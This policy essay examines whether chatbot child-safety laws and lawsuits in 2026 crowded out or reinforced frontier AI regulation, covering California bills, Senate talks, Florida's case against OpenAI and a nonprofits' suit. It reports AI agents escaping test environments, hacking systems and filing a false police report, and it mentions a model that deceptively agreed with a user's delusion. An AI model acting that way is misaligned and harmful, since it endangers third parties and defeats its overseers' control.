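On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on certifying AI evaluators, and AB 1405, on registering AI auditors. He signed the children's online safety bills, including Adam's Law, the next day. According to Lau and colleagues, he also signed seven data centre bills later that month and 13 more AI bills on September 30.

If children's bills left legislators too little time for general AI bills, the effect should have appeared in California, which has considered more ambitious chatbot bills than almost any other state. Legislators there introduced two general AI bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in early 2025 and kept working on them through the fights over SB 243, AB 1064 and Adam's Law. The order of the signings doesn't show that one law helped the other, because they were only a day apart and governors group bills for publicity.

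The connections between the bills are better evidence of reinforcement. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote both AB 1405 and the vetoed AB 1064. The audit section of Adam's Law is also designed to fit AB 1405. Companies can use AB 1405's registry to find a child safety auditor, and Adam's Law gives auditors paying clients. The auditing profession might take years longer to develop if it had to wait for a law on frontier AI.

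But this benefit could be small. An auditor who spends ten years checking companies' child safety records will learn a lot about age settings and crisis protocols but very little about whether a model hides its abilities in a test.

California's legislature is also a poor guide to others. Its members work nearly all year with a large staff and pass hundreds of bills. Idaho's legislature, which enacted a chatbot law in 2026, usually meets for about three months. A committee there might have to choose between a bill on AI companions and one on frontier models.

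### The crowded Senate calendar

The most direct evidence of crowding out comes from Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had scheduled a markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill, before the August 2026 recess. He cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, according to Stan. The same committee handles both subjects, so work on one could delay the other.

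The bill that Cruz was negotiating with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would have gone further than any existing American law on frontier models. According to Stan, who relies on a Reuters report, the September draft would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

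The dispute between the House and Senate over KOSA was also about a duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Senators were therefore considering an obligation for frontier developers that the House would not place on social media companies. They may have borrowed the duty from the children's bills, but the evidence is thin because SB 1047 had already proposed one for frontier models. The power to block a release has no counterpart in the children's bills and looks more like drug regulation.

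Cruz's cancelled markup probably hurt the bill less than it appears. Negotiators had still not published a text in mid-September, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that the two parties did not agree on the bill and that any markup would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A chairman who lacks the votes for one bill has a good reason to spend the committee's time on another, and children's safety is an easy explanation to give in public.

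Two narrower AI safety bills also failed in the Senate that month. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted to require a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control, according to Everett and Gold, and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had a separate bill. Both asked for unanimous consent, which skips most debate but which any senator can block. Republican senators blocked both attempts, according to Lau and colleagues. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would keep trying.

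Child safety doesn't seem to have been the reason Congress hadn't set guardrails on AI. President Trump had called concern about AI a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also reports that neither party had united behind a plan, and that some Democrats and safety advocates disliked that the leading House bill would override state laws. Senator John Barrasso did mention a tight schedule and other priorities, but with the president and the speaker opposed, more time would probably not have been enough.

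The careers of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal fit reinforcement better. They co-sponsor the GUARD Act on companion chatbots and a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They introduced the testing bill in September 2025, a month before the GUARD Act, so the GUARD Act can't have led them to it. But Blumenthal had been working on KOSA, a child safety bill, since 2022.

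### Florida's request and the nonprofits' lawsuit

Florida's suit against OpenAI shows how a case about children can grow to include fears of losing control of AI. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed it in June 2026. On September 28 he asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that, while the case continued, would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT.

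According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state also requested that OpenAI stop collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. In the motion, the state also objected to the chatbot's use of first-person language. Its evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. Because Sam Altman had endorsed slowing down AI development, the state argued that OpenAI had in effect asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

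When the agent incidents became public, Florida was already suing OpenAI on the theory that the company had misled people about safety, so Uthmeier could act quickly without starting a new case. This is probably the best example of child safety litigation making it easier for a state to act on advanced AI, though a state could have brought a consumer protection case over the agents alone, as California did in November.

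Combining child safety and AI development in one motion also carries a risk for people who care mainly about frontier models. The judge could grant everything Florida asked for on children and nothing on development. Ordering OpenAI to correct its advertising or get parents' consent is ordinary work for a consumer protection court, but supervising the development of new models is not.

The state court does not appear to have ruled on the motion for an injunction by early December. A federal judge had returned the case to that court earlier in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

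A second suit, filed in San Francisco on November 12, is almost entirely about advanced AI. Four nonprofits asked a court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. One is Heat Initiative, the children's group that helped test Character.AI's chatbots in 2025. The others are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, who sued TikTok and Discord over children's safety when he was attorney general of New Jersey.

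The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their allegations that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. The opening pages of the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) contain little about children. They describe agents that tried to hack a university library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and they quote the companies' leaders on the danger of catastrophe. The complaint concludes that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm.

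Mostly people and experience carried over from the children's campaign to this suit. The plaintiffs don't argue that a chatbot is a defective product or that it addicted anyone. Their claim will be hard to win because a court would have to decide that building frontier models is itself unlawful or unfair, and then order five of the world's richest companies to stop. No court has tested the argument yet.

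### Money and staff

The nonprofits also told the court that AI had forced them to divert resources from other planned work. This appears to be evidence of crowding out, but in the opposite direction from the usual fear, since a children's group would be spending time on frontier risk. The groups had a legal reason to make this claim. A private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test by spending its resources on a threat to its mission. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't show how much work the groups gave up or what that work was.

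Children's groups and AI safety groups mostly draw on different donors. For years, much of the money for work on frontier risk has come from technology fortunes, including those of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn. The funders of Common Sense Media's youth institute include the Walton Family Foundation. A foundation that gives to children's causes was unlikely to fund research on models that resist correction, so its gift to the institute takes little away from that research. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation could fund either the institute or the research, so their support for the institute is more likely to draw money away from the research.

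The trade-off is easier to see inside a single organization. Someone at the Future of Life Institute who spends a week on the form for reporting harm from AI companions can't spend that week on superintelligence. But the institute also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had funded 30 projects to produce material about AI safety, so it has hardly abandoned the subject. Comparing these groups' grants and staff time before and after they took up harms to children would show whether that work displaced work on advanced AI, but nobody seems to have compiled the records.

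Child safety and concern about advanced AI could also both crowd out attention to civil rights. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the newspaper that money flowing to the opposing AI camps had polarized the field when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. People whom automated systems wrongly reject for jobs, for example, fall outside both causes and have no comparable coalition behind them.

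### Google's two classes of harm

Google's policy plan of June 2026 would formalize the separation between rules for the most capable models and rules for chatbots and other common systems. It proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO, for the most capable models. The industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and company and independent representatives would govern it. FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before a model's release. For common systems, Google thinks the government can generally apply or update existing laws and does not need a new regulator.

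In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) objects that this division makes everyday harms look less important. Existing laws depend on identifying a specific act, an injured person and a responsible company, while dependence on a chatbot develops gradually. He fears that frontier risks will crowd out attention to ordinary harms, because cyberattacks and biological weapons are "dramatic and easy to imagine". Campaigners for frontier safety usually make the opposite complaint, that the public finds their subject too remote.

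A specialist frontier regulator makes sense because few consumer protection lawyers can judge whether a model is dangerously good at biology, and a regulator with both jobs might neglect one. But separating frontier regulation from consumer protection works badly for sycophancy. Suppose a model keeps agreeing with a teenager's delusion while its written reasoning contains the correct answer, as happened with false beliefs in the SPINE tests. Under Google's plan, consumer law would probably deal with the harm to the teenager. A frontier regulator concerned with weapons and hacking might never hear about the case, although alignment researchers would want to study it.

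Separate regulators could reduce this problem by sharing incident reports and test results. Another concern is that companies would fund FARO and have representatives in its governing structure. Gondwe suggests a public-interest majority on the board. Parents and children's groups might reasonably ask for some of those seats.

### How much did September's alarm explain?

The main rival explanation for the events of late 2026 is that AI companies lost control of some of their agents and the public noticed. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that went viral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slower pace, and companies disclosed a series of agent incidents. Lau and colleagues write that the debate over slowing frontier development dominated US technology policy that month, even though Newsom also signed the country's most detailed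 chatbot law for children. If either subject crowded out the other in September, the frontier debate probably drew attention away from the children's laws.

The table separates what began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July from what came later.

| Development | When it began | Connection with child safety work |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Early 2025 | AB 1405's author also wrote AB 1064, and Adam's Law relies on its registry |
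| Google's two-class plan | June 2026 | Leaves most chatbot harms to existing law |
| Florida's case | Suit in June 2026, injunction request in September | The same motion covers minors and model development |
| Senate draft on frontier models | Builds on a bill from the previous Congress | Cruz postponed a markup to work on children's bills |
| Nonprofits' suit | November 2026 | A children's group is one of four plaintiffs |

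Alarm over the agent incidents doesn't explain why California's legislators started on SB 813 and AB 1405, or why Google wanted a frontier regulator, but it explains most of the urgency elsewhere. Families had been suing chatbot companies since October 2024, mainly for compensation and safer products. Florida's evidence for restricting model development and the nonprofits' opening allegations came largely from those incidents. If OpenAI's agents hadn't left their test environments, there would probably have been no suit in November, however many parents had testified.

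The children's campaign had more influence on who responded and how quickly. Florida already had a case under way, and Heat Initiative and Platkin had experience confronting technology companies. Some of the response would have happened without them, since Public Citizen has been suing companies and governments for decades and California sued OpenAI over the agents under laws that long predate chatbots.

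Legislatures will provide a better test in 2027. Researchers could compare states that enacted child safety laws for chatbots in 2025 and 2026 with similar states that did not, and count how many in each group go on to pass rules for frontier models. They would have to account for states that pass one AI law probably being more likely than average to pass another. Otherwise they would find reinforcement even where the child safety law had made no difference.
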